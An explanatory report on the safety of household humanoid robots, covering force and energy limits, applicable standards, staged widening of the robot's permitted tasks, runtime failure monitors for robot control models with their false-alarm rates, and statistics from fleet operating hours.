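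Road to VR points out that operators who wear a virtual reality headset can't feel what the robot touches. In a Wall Street Journal test quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025), NEO nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher, even though a person was controlling it throughout. Human judgement did not prevent that hazard because the difficulty was keeping the robot balanced. NEO's hands have since gained attention for touch sensing and force control, but in *Home robots can already walk* (2026), Vargas still considered reliable autonomy the missing part.

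In April 2026, the first robots from 1X's new factory were going mainly to its own employees to test at home, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). Restricting who uses the robots in this way is sensible because employees know what the robot can't do and can easily report a near miss. These reasons apply less well to the employees' children and guests.

Agility restricts the place first and 1X restricts the robot's body and the objects it handles, but both use human intervention and expect to widen what the robot may do. They disagree mainly about where a robot can learn to be safe in a home. Agility's approach has the advantage of keeping mistakes behind a barrier, while 1X's lets the company learn from the mistakes that are relevant to safety in a home.

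### Why limits on force are different

A rule against operating near children works only if the robot recognises a child, but a limit on the strength of its motors doesn't depend on what the robot recognises. If an arm's motors can't push with more than 50 newtons (about the weight of 5 kg), that limit applies whether the arm pushes against a toddler, a cat or something nobody thought to list. It also holds for every instruction, in every home, after every software update and when a remote operator makes a mistake.

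Much of the argument against test coverage doesn't apply to limits of this kind. The maker doesn't need to know what share of situations it has tested, because it can measure the arm's greatest force on a bench and test the ways the limit could fail. It also doesn't need to assume that the robot policy generalizes, because a policy that behaves absurdly in a new kitchen still can't exceed the limit.

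Limiting the motors' force is not enough by itself, because a moving arm keeps moving until something stops it. The energy of a moving object is:

E = ½mv²

A moving object has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v is its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. The average force in a collision is that energy divided by the distance over which the object stops. If an arm that acts like a 2 kg weight hits somebody at one metre a second, it carries 1 joule. Stopping it within 2 mm takes an average force of 500 newtons, but padding that compresses by 2 cm reduces this to 50 newtons. A soft, light and slow robot is therefore safer than a hard, heavy or fast one running the same program.

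A geared limb can carry much more energy than its visible motion suggests. *Motor Physics* (2024), a tutorial by an employee of 1X, starts with a 3 kg wheel turning at 5 radians a second, which carries 3 joules. It then splits the mass into two wheels, geared so that one turns ten times as fast as the other. From outside, the slow wheel and its lever look the same as before, but the total energy is now about 150 joules. At a gear ratio of 100 it is about 15,000 joules, because the fast wheel's energy grows with the square of the ratio.

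Few real motors contain a wheel 80 cm across, so the example exaggerates the amounts. But the squared relationship still holds, which is why 1X uses motors that produce a lot of turning force at low speed and need little gearing. The relationship also means a tester can't judge an arm's danger by how fast its hand moves.

1X also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250 for NEO. HIC comes from car crash tests and combines how sharply a blow accelerates the head with how long the blow lasts. A low value is a good sign, but the specification doesn't give the speed or point of impact, so a buyer can't tell whether the figure covers NEO's hand at full speed or the whole robot falling on somebody. Merritt (2026) describes NEO as slow, yet 1X lists a hand speed of up to 8 metres a second and a running speed of up to 6.2. Software may keep the robot well below these speeds in a living room,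 but that protection would depend on the software working, unlike the protection from NEO's low weight.

### What a gentle robot can still do

A limit on a robot's force or speed applies to only some of the energy in a kitchen. The table uses 1X's figures for NEO's weight, speed, arm payload and battery. The figure for the fall is based on an assumed 80 cm drop in the robot's centre of mass.

| Source | Energy |
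|---|---|
| NEO walking | 29 joules |
| An 8 kg load dropped from one metre | 80 joules |
| NEO falling over | 235 joules |
| NEO running at top speed | 575 joules |
| A litre of boiling water cooling to body temperature | 260,000 joules |
| NEO's full battery | 3,000,000 joules |

Energy alone doesn't determine whether someone is injured, since a warm bath contains far more energy than a scalding cup of tea. But the table shows why a limit that makes collisions harmless doesn't stop a robot from scalding someone with a kettle. Lifting a litre of water takes only about 10 newtons, and tipping it over someone takes less.

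A limit on force does not make a knife safe, because the blade concentrates the force on a small area. Ten newtons spread over 20 square centimetres of padded palm exert a pressure of 5 kilopascals, which is barely noticeable. If the same force acts through one square millimetre of blade, the pressure is 2,000 times as high. A maker could set a much lower limit for when the robot holds something sharp, but the robot would then have to detect that the object is sharp.

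A robot can also cause a fire with very little force, for example by turning a gas knob, laying a tea towel on a hob or blocking a heater's vent. Its battery is another fire hazard, and padding doesn't reduce that risk.

Frail people make it hard to choose a safe limit. A push that a healthy adult wouldn't notice may knock over somebody who is unsteady, and they can then be injured by hitting the floor. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) covers only blows to the head, so it doesn't measure the risk of a broken hip. The personal care standard, ISO 13482, covers users of any age or ability, but according to ISO's summary, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed when the standard was published.

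A robot has to be strong enough to do its tasks. Holding up 8 kg, about the payload 1X lists for NEO's arm, takes about 80 newtons of upward force. Carrying 25 kg takes about 245 newtons, and lifting 70 kg, as 1X says NEO can, takes almost 690. A robot that can lift a full laundry basket can also press a person's hand against a worktop with about the same force, unless something limits its force near people.

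Many designs would vary the force limit, allowing more force for lifting and less for contact with a person. But the limit then depends on whether the robot can tell a hand from a laundry basket, so the maker must still test perception, and the limit no longer protects people when the robot misunderstands a situation. The best protection therefore comes from the part of the limit that never changes, such as the robot's mass, and from choosing useful jobs that need little strength.

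Mobile robots in warehouses stay safe by avoiding contact, but Tech Briefs quotes Wise as saying that "the core value of a humanoid is to go out and touch things".

### What the rules require

No published international standard fully covers a walking, general-purpose robot in a home. The main rules in early December 2026 were as follows.

| Rule | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the workcells around them | Published in early 2025 |
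| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile servant robots | Current, with a revision in final approval in September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively, such as those on two legs | Unpublished in September 2026, with no announced date |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery on the EU market, including robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Structure, functions and performance, and simulation test platforms | Approved, and in effect from 1 April 2027 |
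| China's planned mandatory standards | Nine topics, including mechanical and electrical safety | Open for comments on the plans from 3 to 9 December |

ISO 10218 has the most detailed rules for robots that share work with people. The 2025 revision added the requirements for collaborative applications that ISO had published separately, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It also defines new classes of robot, with safety functions and test methods for each. These requirements concern industrial settings, where an employer can assess the risk of each application before the work starts. People don't usually do this before asking a robot at home to do a chore such as clearing the table.

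ISO 13482 is the standard that comes closest to covering a household robot, and it can cover harm to pets and property as well as to people. But it excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and NEO's listed running speed is 6.2 metres a second, or about 22 km/h. Limiting NEO to 20 km/h would bring it within the standard's scope.

The revision was still awaiting publication when Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a French guide to the coming EU rules. The guide reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published. Agility helped write ISO 25785-1, which may suit its Digit robot well once published, but that standard's scope is also industrial.

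The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, will take effect before these standards are ready. As under the directive, makers' risk assessments have to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. If a maker forbids using the robot to load the dishwasher near children, it must therefore still consider what happens when a tired parent switches the robot on during breakfast. A warning in the manual may be part of the solution, but safety engineers normally try to remove a hazard by design first, then add protective devices, and rely on instructions only for the risk that remains.

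The French guide also stresses that the relevant standard depends on what a robot does rather than how it looks. The same humanoid may fall under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. Before talking to a maker, a company should therefore define where the robot will work, what it will do, which people it will encounter and under what conditions. This amounts to writing an operational design domain (ODD), which requires more detail than "anything around the house".

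China has moved quickly, though little of its work is binding yet. Five of its first six national standards for humanoids set out technical requirements for matters such as the robot's body, perception and decision-making, according to Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). The sixth specifies platforms for simulated tests, so that different laboratories can reproduce each other's results. This could make robots easier to compare, but the simulations may not represent the conditions that robots meet in use.

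The mandatory standards are at a much earlier stage and haven't been written, so no maker can comply with them yet. On 2 December, China's industry ministry announced that it would take comments on plans to write them (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The planned ethics standard deals mostly with privacy and emotional dependence, but it would also require a user to confirm before the robot makes intimate physical contact. Mechanical safety, which has more to do with accidents, is one of the eight other topics.

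### What restriction costs

The usual objection to these restrictions is that they remove the reason to buy the robot. Lee doubts that a robot safe only around healthy adults in standard rooms is a home robot. A $20,000 machine that only loads the dishwasher would be a bad purchase, and a rule against using the robot around children would exclude many of the families who most want help.

But some restrictions inconvenience the owner more than others. Someone whose robot does the laundry, tidies the floor and puts away the shopping loses little if it can't carry boiling water, and that restriction removes one of the worst hazards. A ban on bleach or gas hobs has similar advantages. Robot vacuums show that people will buy a machine for a single task. The objection is therefore strong against narrow limits on people and homes, but much weaker against a list of permitted tasks and objects, which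 is also the restriction that helps testers most.

Restricted robots can become more useful if their makers gather evidence and then widen the domain, and Agility's plan depends on this. But an effective restriction prevents the maker from collecting evidence about whatever is excluded. A thousand hours in a workcell show how well Digit moves totes but reveal almost nothing about whether it would notice a toddler, because the barrier keeps toddlers out.

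A maker can gather evidence about how a robot would work near children without first exposing a child to the full risk. It can run the child detector in real homes with the robot's arms switched off, and have people check the recordings for children that the detector missed. It can send dolls and padded dummies into a test kitchen. Then it can let the robot work near children for a trial period, with a trained adult within reach of a stop button.

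### Evidence for each widening

The evidence should match what the maker adds. A general record of good performance doesn't show that a robot is ready for stairs.

| Addition | Evidence that should come first |
|---|---|
| A type of room | Tests in many such rooms, chosen at random where possible, plus tests of rare fixtures such as loose gas knobs |
| A task | A hazard analysis, and tests that start from the states other permitted tasks leave behind |
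| An object | Rates of dropping, spilling and failing to recognise it, and a sensor for its dangerous property if cameras can't detect it |
| A group of people | Separate results for that group, and limits on force based on what injures its members |
| Less supervision | A log of every time an operator stepped in, with a judgement of what the robot would otherwise have done |
| More speed, force or mass | New collision measurements, and a repeat of earlier tests in which people came close |

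Coverage can help plan these tests. If the dishwasher robot's maker wants to allow children in the kitchen, it adds one value to one of the twelve factors. That creates 55 new pairs of values, such as a child with a knife in the gripper or a child on a wet floor. Five well-chosen tests could include all 55, but the maker would have to repeat the dangerous pairs many times to measure how often the robot hurts a child. Deciding how many hours of real use should follow is a separate statistical question.

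A maker learns more if it allows one new thing at a time. If it allows children and hot drinks in the same update, it has to consider scalds to children immediately, and a rise in accidents will be harder to explain. The order matters too. If the maker adds a second mapped kitchen before it allows children, it can find out whether the robot relied on some feature of the first kitchen without exposing children, who are the most likely to be hurt if it did.

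Supervision is especially easy to remove too early. An operator may rarely step in because the robot is very safe, or because the operator has overlooked several near misses. To check, the maker can have a second person review a random sample of the recordings without knowing what the operator did. The maker should also count problems the operator caused, since those could make the robot look worse than it would be alone.

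Software updates can widen a robot's domain without anybody deciding to widen it. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every update, but an update that teaches the robot to open a new kind of cupboard may also give it access to the bleach inside. The maker should therefore compare the permitted tasks and objects before and after each update, and keep new abilities switched off until it has tested them for hazards.

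Whoever judges the evidence should preferably have no stake in the sale. Agility's low revenue so far is a good reason for its customers to insist on the outside validation it proposes. The reviewer needs the power to recommend narrowing the domain as well as widening it. If robots start dropping hot dishes, the maker can send an overnight update that stops the whole fleet from picking them up, but an owner with weak hands may by then depend on the robot to take dinner out of the oven.

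## Monitoring for novelty while the robot works

A maker that can't test its robot in every kitchen, or keep it out of the untested ones, can still check for problems while the robot works. A runtime monitor is a component that does this and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when it finds one. In the kitchen with the loose gas knobs, a monitor might stop the arm before it brushed against the knobs, even if nobody at the company had thought of that hazard. The maker wouldn't need a complete list of dangerous situations, provided the monitor could detect them.

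Several research groups have built monitors for vision-language-action models (VLAs), and some work well in experiments. However, most of these monitors are designed to detect something other than danger.

### Novelty, failure and danger

A situation is novel, or "out of distribution", if it differs from those the robot met in training or tests. A monitor can look for novelty, for signs that the robot is about to fail its task, or for signs that something is about to cause harm. Novelty, failure and harm do not imply one another.

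| Situation | Novel? | Will the task fail? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new poster on the kitchen wall | Yes | No | No |
| A hot pan in its usual place | No | No | Yes |
| A robot stuck at a drawer it knows | No | Yes | No |
| A lamp whose cord is caught round a glass pitcher | Only in how the objects are connected | No | Yes |

In Tsai and colleagues' lamp example, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar objects would find none. A monitor for task failure might not react either, because the robot can put the lamp where its owner wanted it while the pitcher smashes on the floor. To detect the danger, the robot has to predict what the cord will do when the lamp moves. If it can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask the owner.

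The hot pan is also difficult because it can look the same as a cold one. If the images are identical, a monitor that uses only those images must give the same output for both pans. A heat sensor would help, but more training wouldn't. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, policies receive colour images, distances and the robot's own joint positions. The simulator also tracks temperature, according to Tsai and colleagues, but doesn't give it to the policies.

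A robot's predictions can fail even when its inputs resemble its training data. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts where a person's joints will move next, so that a robot arm can keep clear of them. The system's novelty monitor distinguished images of people from a dataset of tiger poses almost perfectly. But in 436 cases a person moved outside the predicted region, and the monitor flagged only two of these cases. The test recordings came from the same dataset as the training recordings, so there was little novelty to detect.

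### Distance from the training data

A VLA converts images and an instruction into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and its last layer converts these into movements. The numbers that enter the last layer are called features. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure novelty by comparing the robot's current features with those from its training data:

1. After training, they run the training examples through the policy and record the features.
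2. They calculate the average of each feature, how much it varies, and how the features vary together.
3. While the robot works, they calculate how far its current features are from the average, relative to the usual variation.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

This measure is called the Mahalanobis distance. Its square is:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of current features, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is a table of how the features vary, separately and together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to ((f − μ) / σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. A value 5 away from the average then gives 0.25 if the standard deviation is 10, but 25 if it is 1.

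The policies in these experiments plan a chunk of several movements at once, so Seligmann and colleagues calculate a distance for each movement in the chunk and use the largest. The policies also build their movements from random starting numbers. The researchers keep those numbers fixed so that the distance changes only when the robot's situation does.

VLA-FAIL combines this distance with a check on whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The robot carries out only the first part of each chunk before it plans again, so the end of the old plan overlaps the start of the new one. If successive plans keep giving different positions for the hand where they overlap, the policy is probably going wrong. The monitor raises an alarm if either the distance or the difference between plans is too large.

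Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six real tasks with two policies, one of them Physical Intelligence's π0.5, using about 80 runs per task for each policy. They scored each method on how well it caught failures without raising false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. For π0.5 on a kitchen task, the plan check scored 0.99 and the distance scored 0.62. On a drawer task, the distance did slightly better, at 0.69 against 0.62. The plan check worked well when a failing robot made jerky movements, and the distance tended to work better when the robot kept repeating the same attempt. Running both methods slowed the policies by 1% to 2%.

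VLA-FAIL can miss a failure if the robot's features look ordinary and its plans agree, for example when the robot stops halfway or ignores the instruction. It might also miss the failure if the robot smoothly pulled the lamp and took the pitcher with it. Seligmann and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety, and they warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for robots that work around people.

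Even a better measure of distance would have limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect novelty reliably in general if it sees only familiar examples and assumes nothing about the novel ones. For example, two homes may resemble the training data equally well, but a mug in a new colour may turn up in one and a pan with a cracked handle in the other. The monitor has to set its boundary between familiar and novel before it sees either object, and a boundary that suits one home may not suit the other. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which novelty detection is learnable, so a maker should state what its monitor assumes about novel situations.

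### A score learned from past failures

A monitor can instead be trained to recognize failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses the same kind of features as VLA-FAIL but learns from both successful and failed runs. The researchers ran VLAs on a range of tasks, labelled each run as a success or a failure, and trained a small neural network to give higher scores to features from the failed runs. In one simulation, features from failing runs clustered in the same region even when the tasks differed, which suggested that one detector could work for many tasks.

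The table shows how well SAFE's scores separated failures from successes. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four benchmarks | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Real robot arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

For the real arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of the training, repeating this with five different choices of tasks. The drop to 64.2% matters because a general-purpose robot will often face tasks that its detector has never seen. Every other method tried on the real arm did worse on new tasks. A score based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 75.5% to 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the real tasks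 were so varied that their failures had little in common.

In one simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot could have done much wrong. Warnings this early could be useful, since a robot that hasn't picked anything up can safely decline the job. They may also mean that the detector had partly learned which tasks and starting positions were difficult, and that knowledge might not carry over to a new home.

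SAFE's training labels record only whether the robot completed the task. One of the 13 real tasks was to put a knife on a plate. A run that did this dangerously would still have counted as a success, and training would have lowered SAFE's failure score for similar movements.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, point out that SAFE also labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even though a robot that drops a carrot beside a bowl may have picked it up perfectly. Their detector compares the highest-scoring moment of a failed run with the highest-scoring moment of a successful one. It also learns to keep the score low until the failure seems to begin. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag) was up to 11.7 points higher than that of the best earlier detector of this type. Although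 its timing is better, it still learns from labels of task success, so it doesn't detect danger as such.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

All these monitors need a threshold. If it is too low, they interrupt good runs, and if it is too high, they miss failures. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past runs and guarantees a limit on false alarms.

Suppose a maker records 99 successful runs, notes the highest failure score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 scores. If the robot then completes another successful run in the same kind of situation as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

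In general, for n past runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score with this rank, counting from the smallest:

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The proof requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, or even that they distinguish failures from successes. With a 5% limit, a monitor that produced random scores would still satisfy the guarantee, interrupting about 5% of successful runs, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. A strict limit also requires a lot of data. For a limit of one false alarm in 10,000 runs, the maker needs at least 9,999 successful runs. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run, but the reasoning is similar.

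The proof assumes that the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their probabilities. If dim light in a new kitchen raises all the scores so much that most successful runs exceed the threshold, the monitor will interrupt most successful runs, whatever limit its maker chose. If the new kitchen lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer, but the monitor also misses more failures.

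Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability is unlikely to hold in unseen situations. *SAFE* gives some evidence of this. The researchers set thresholds using familiar tasks and then applied them to new ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five sets of experiments. A maker therefore can't count on the guarantee in new situations, where the robot most needs the monitor.

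### Calibrating for changed conditions

One remedy is to include changed conditions in the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reran the policies with distracting objects, a changed background and reworded instructions. It used these extra runs to improve SAFE, then tested the improved version under other changes, which for the real arm included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions.

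The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures the detector caught. A perfect score is 1. The first column shows the score a rule would get by calling every run a failure.

| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
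| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the real arm, both did worse than a rule that calls every run a failure. That rule scored 0.73 because about 58% of those runs failed (a figure inferred from the score), but a robot that followed it would never finish a job. The scores are averages over nine thresholds, with permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, so a robot maker that chose one suitable threshold might get better results.

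Changing both the images and the wording helped more than changing either alone. In simulation with OpenVLA, the F1 score was 0.96 with both changed and 0.92 with only the images changed. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse under changes they didn't include, and that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee. People have to choose which changes to include, as they do with test scenarios, and extra runs with plush toys on the table may not help a robot that meets a tangled lamp cord.

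### How often the alarm would be wrong

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because a monitor makes so many checks. Suppose the household robot's monitor checks for danger once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks it makes when the robot is safe. If the robot works three hours a day, the monitor makes 10,800 checks and stops the robot unnecessarily about eleven times.

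Nearly all the monitor's alarms would be false. If real danger arises once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 95% of cases, it raises an average of 0.95 correct alarms in that time. Its 3.6 million checks over the same period also produce about 3,600 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 3,800 is real, so an owner would probably stop paying attention long before a real one came.

To reduce false alarms to one a month, the maker would need an error rate of about one in 324,000 checks. Even then, the robot would raise about eleven false alarms for every real danger. These figures are based on counting every wrong check as a separate alarm, but a confusing scene might cause twenty wrong checks in a row, which an owner would experience as one interruption.

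Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar gap. They covered part of a simulated robot's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a monitor to recognise the moments just before a failure. Within failed runs, it gave a higher score to a moment near the failure than to an earlier one 97.2% of the time. But when they left the image uncovered, the monitor still raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run. Some of these may have been correct, since the robot often failed with a clear view too.

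The 97.2% also came from an easy test, because Mahato and Ren used the same tasks and starting positions to train and test the monitor. When they shook the camera image instead of covering part of it, without retraining the monitor, the figure fell to 68.9%.

False alarms interrupt a system more often when it needs many good inputs in a row. Thumm and colleagues' predictor uses the last 50 body positions. If the novelty monitor rejected 5% of them at random, the chance that at least one of the 50 was missing would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92.3%, so the system would hardly ever work. The researchers instead fill the gaps with earlier predictions. This cut interruptions by 24%, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover reused predictions.

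The burden of a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. If it only pauses for two seconds, about eleven false alarms a day would hardly bother anyone. If each alarm called a remote operator, a fleet of 10,000 robots would make 108,000 calls a day, and at one minute per call the company would need 225 people working eight-hour shifts.

A maker could also have a slower, more careful check confirm each alarm. If that check confirmed 95% of real dangers and 1% of false alarms, one in 41 of the remaining alarms would be real, instead of one in 3,800. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Tsai and colleagues warn that a robot's planner, monitor and controller may all rely on the same outdated picture of the room, in which case their agreement proves little.

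### Whether a safe response exists

A correct alarm helps only if the robot can then do something safe. No single response is safe in every situation.

| Response | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | The robot is carrying a hot drink, or has left a pan on the heat |
| Let go | The object is heavy or sharp, and somebody's foot is underneath |
| Cut the power | The robot has two legs and needs power to balance |
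| Put the load down | The only surface within reach is unstable, or melts |
| Call a person | The danger will arrive before the person does |

A two-legged robot such as Agility's Digit needs to come to a controlled stop before its power goes off. Otherwise, a false alarm from the monitor could cause an accident, such as a 30 kg humanoid collapsing onto a toddler.

Tsai and colleagues divide the problem into whether a protection is valid and whether it is viable. A protection is valid if the rules the robot is following match what safety requires at that moment, given the surroundings and earlier events. It is viable if the robot still has a way to obey those rules. In the lamp example, a rule that only keeps the arm away from the pitcher is invalid because it ignores the cord, so even obeying it perfectly would not protect the pitcher.

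Validity can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, someone interrupts it while it rinses the cloth, and the owner later asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth may look clean when it isn't. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot remember that the cloth is unsafe until it rechecks the cloth, rather than trust a record that the cleaning step is finished.

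Some evidence suggests that working out the right safety rule is harder than obeying it. Tsai and colleagues describe CORE, a system that works out safety rules from camera images and keeps a walking robot out of dangerous areas. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correct boundary.

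Whether the robot can still stop safely after an alarm depends largely on time. In an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki, a robot arm carrying water needed an extra 0.14 seconds to stop more gently. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 21 cm in that time, so the alarm has to come earlier when the robot is carrying a full glass than when the glass is empty.

The delay runs from a change in the room to a change in the robot's movement. The cameras have to capture the change, the policy has to process it, and the robot may already be committed to its next few movements. A monitor can add to the delay by checking that the problem is real. VLA-FAIL smooths its measure of disagreement between plans so heavily that it takes seven rounds of planning to register half of a sudden change. The smoothing reduces false alarms, but it makes the monitor too slow to respond to a child running into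 the room.

Tsai and colleagues propose several ways to keep a safe response available. A fast controller can react while a larger model is still interpreting the scene. The robot can predict whether it is about to lose its last safe option, and act before that happens. A filter between the policy and the motors can change or block movements that would break a rule. They also want robots to treat safety rules separately from requests, so that a guest's request for something from a forbidden room can't override the owner's ban on entering it. Tsai and colleagues report no experiments of their own.

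They also argue that a robot should get credit for failing a task safely, for example when it can't deliver a hot drink but puts it down well away from everyone.

### Dangerous failures per hour

Safety standards for machines often limit the number of dangerous failures per hour. Robots that share work with people commonly have to meet performance level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Thumm and colleagues worked out how to express a learned system's error rate as dangerous failures per hour.

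One system uses two seconds of a person's movement to predict where 13 joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. It then uses conformal prediction to draw a sphere around each predicted position, large enough to contain the joint 99.99% of the time. Before each movement, the controller checks whether the arm could touch the predicted body before stopping, and blocks the movement if it could. A dangerous failure occurs when the check passes and the arm touches the person anyway.

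The calculation multiplies three numbers:

- The controller makes 900,000 checks an hour, one every four milliseconds.
- At least one joint leaves its sphere in no more than 1.3% of predictions.
- Such an error leads to contact no more than about once in 12 billion cases.

Thumm and colleagues found with 99.999% confidence that dangerous failures occur at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or roughly once in 1.05 million hours, which is just inside the limit. That confidence accounts for chance variation in their samples, but not for the possibility that the samples represent the wrong situations.

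Nearly all the safety in this calculation comes from the third number. The predictions alone could be wrong up to 11,700 times an hour, but most of these errors are harmless because the person is nowhere near the arm. To estimate how often an error would lead to contact, the researchers placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated arm 265 billion times and counted four contacts. To allow for chance, they set the third number at more than five times that rate.

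The figure therefore depends on the simulated situations, in which one person is always within 10 metres of the arm and is in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the person were in its path for 23 minutes an hour and contacts rose in proportion, the robot would exceed the limit almost tenfold. The arm also repeats a recorded pick-and-place movement, which is a reasonable model of factory work but a poor one of a robot that helps somebody cook.

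The random placements also assume that people move independently of the robot. At home, a child may reach for the arm because it is moving, or an adult may step forward to take a cup. A wrong prediction is most likely to matter at these moments.

The data on people's movements are narrow too. The researchers calibrated the spheres with half of one person's recordings and tested them on another person. They left out any movement faster than 2 metres a second, the limit that the relevant standard assumes. The joints left their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, compared with a target of once in 10,000. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it arose between two people in the same dataset, neither of whom was a toddler or used a walking frame.

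Thumm and colleagues say that the figure is necessary but not sufficient for performance level d, which also requires safeguards against faulty hardware and software. Their system has no backup if its single chain of cameras and computers fails. It also covers only contact between the arm and a person, so it would not count a dropped knife. The method is still useful because it requires manufacturers to write down how much time people spend near the robot and what the robot is doing, which other engineers can then challenge.

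### Testing the monitor

A monitor, unlike a longer list of test scenarios, can help in situations that no tester thought of. How much it helps depends on both the alarm and the response. If it detects 60% of dangers in time, and the robot has a safe response in 70% of those cases, it prevents 42% of the accidents that would otherwise happen. That would be a large benefit, but a maker can measure these percentages only for dangers it knows how to stage, which excludes those nobody has thought of.

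The best tests change the danger and as little else as possible. Tsai and colleagues suggest keeping the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same and changing only whether the cord is caught. A useful monitor should react when the cord is caught and let the robot continue when it isn't. If testers used only the dangerous version, a monitor that always raises the alarm would get a perfect score. Testers can make the same comparison with a hot pan and a cold one, or with a clean cloth and one the robot never finished rinsing. The tests should also include new posters and unfamiliar mugs, to show how often harmless novelty stops the robot.

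To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of one kind of danger, a maker needs 59 tests in a row without a miss. A monitor that is good at detecting hot pans may be bad at detecting tangled cords, so each kind of danger needs its own tests, and ten kinds would take 590. Simulation can help find dangerous situations to test. Tsai and colleagues propose starting from realistic household tasks, making small changes, and keeping the versions that bring the robot closer to causing harm or losing its last safe option. They would then repeat the worst cases with real robots, using harmless substitutes such as lukewarm water. If a person has to step in to prevent an accident, the testers should record a rescue, not a success.

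The maker also has to repeat the tests after it updates the policy, because an update can change the features that the monitor relies on. In SAFE, two versions of the same policy, trained for different robots, had such different features that each version needed its own detector.

False alarms are much easier to count in real homes than missed dangers. The maker can let the monitor record its alarms for a few weeks without acting on them, while the robot's other protections stay on, and have people check what was happening each time. But a near miss that sets off no alarm may leave no trace. Misses can also be rare even when the monitor is poor. If the robot meets a real danger once every 1,000 hours, a monitor that misses half of these dangers will miss about one every 2,000 hours, which is nearly two years of use at three hours a day.

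## Evidence from fleet operating hours

Fleet hours are the total operating time of all deployed robots of one design. They can reveal problems that would not show up in any single home. If 5,000 robots each work three hours a day, a monitor that misses one danger every 2,000 hours would miss seven or eight a day across the fleet.

Fleet operating hours also seem to avoid the coverage problem. Testers can run only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, but robots in customer use encounter wet floors, vague instructions and badly placed heaters without anyone having to plan them. Every hour of use is a sample from the operational profile, so the maker only has to count hours and injuries, and doesn't have to list the conditions the robot will meet or how often each one occurs.

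### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet causes serious injuries at an average rate of λ an hour, that this rate never changes, and that one injury makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of injuries in T hours then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k injuries) = (λT)^k e^(−λT) / k!

For no injuries, k is 0 and the formula reduces to e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that an injury-free record leaves plausible, a statistician sets this probability to 5% and solves for λ:

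e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/T, the chance of recording no injuries would have been less than 5%, so 3/T is a 95% upper confidence limit.

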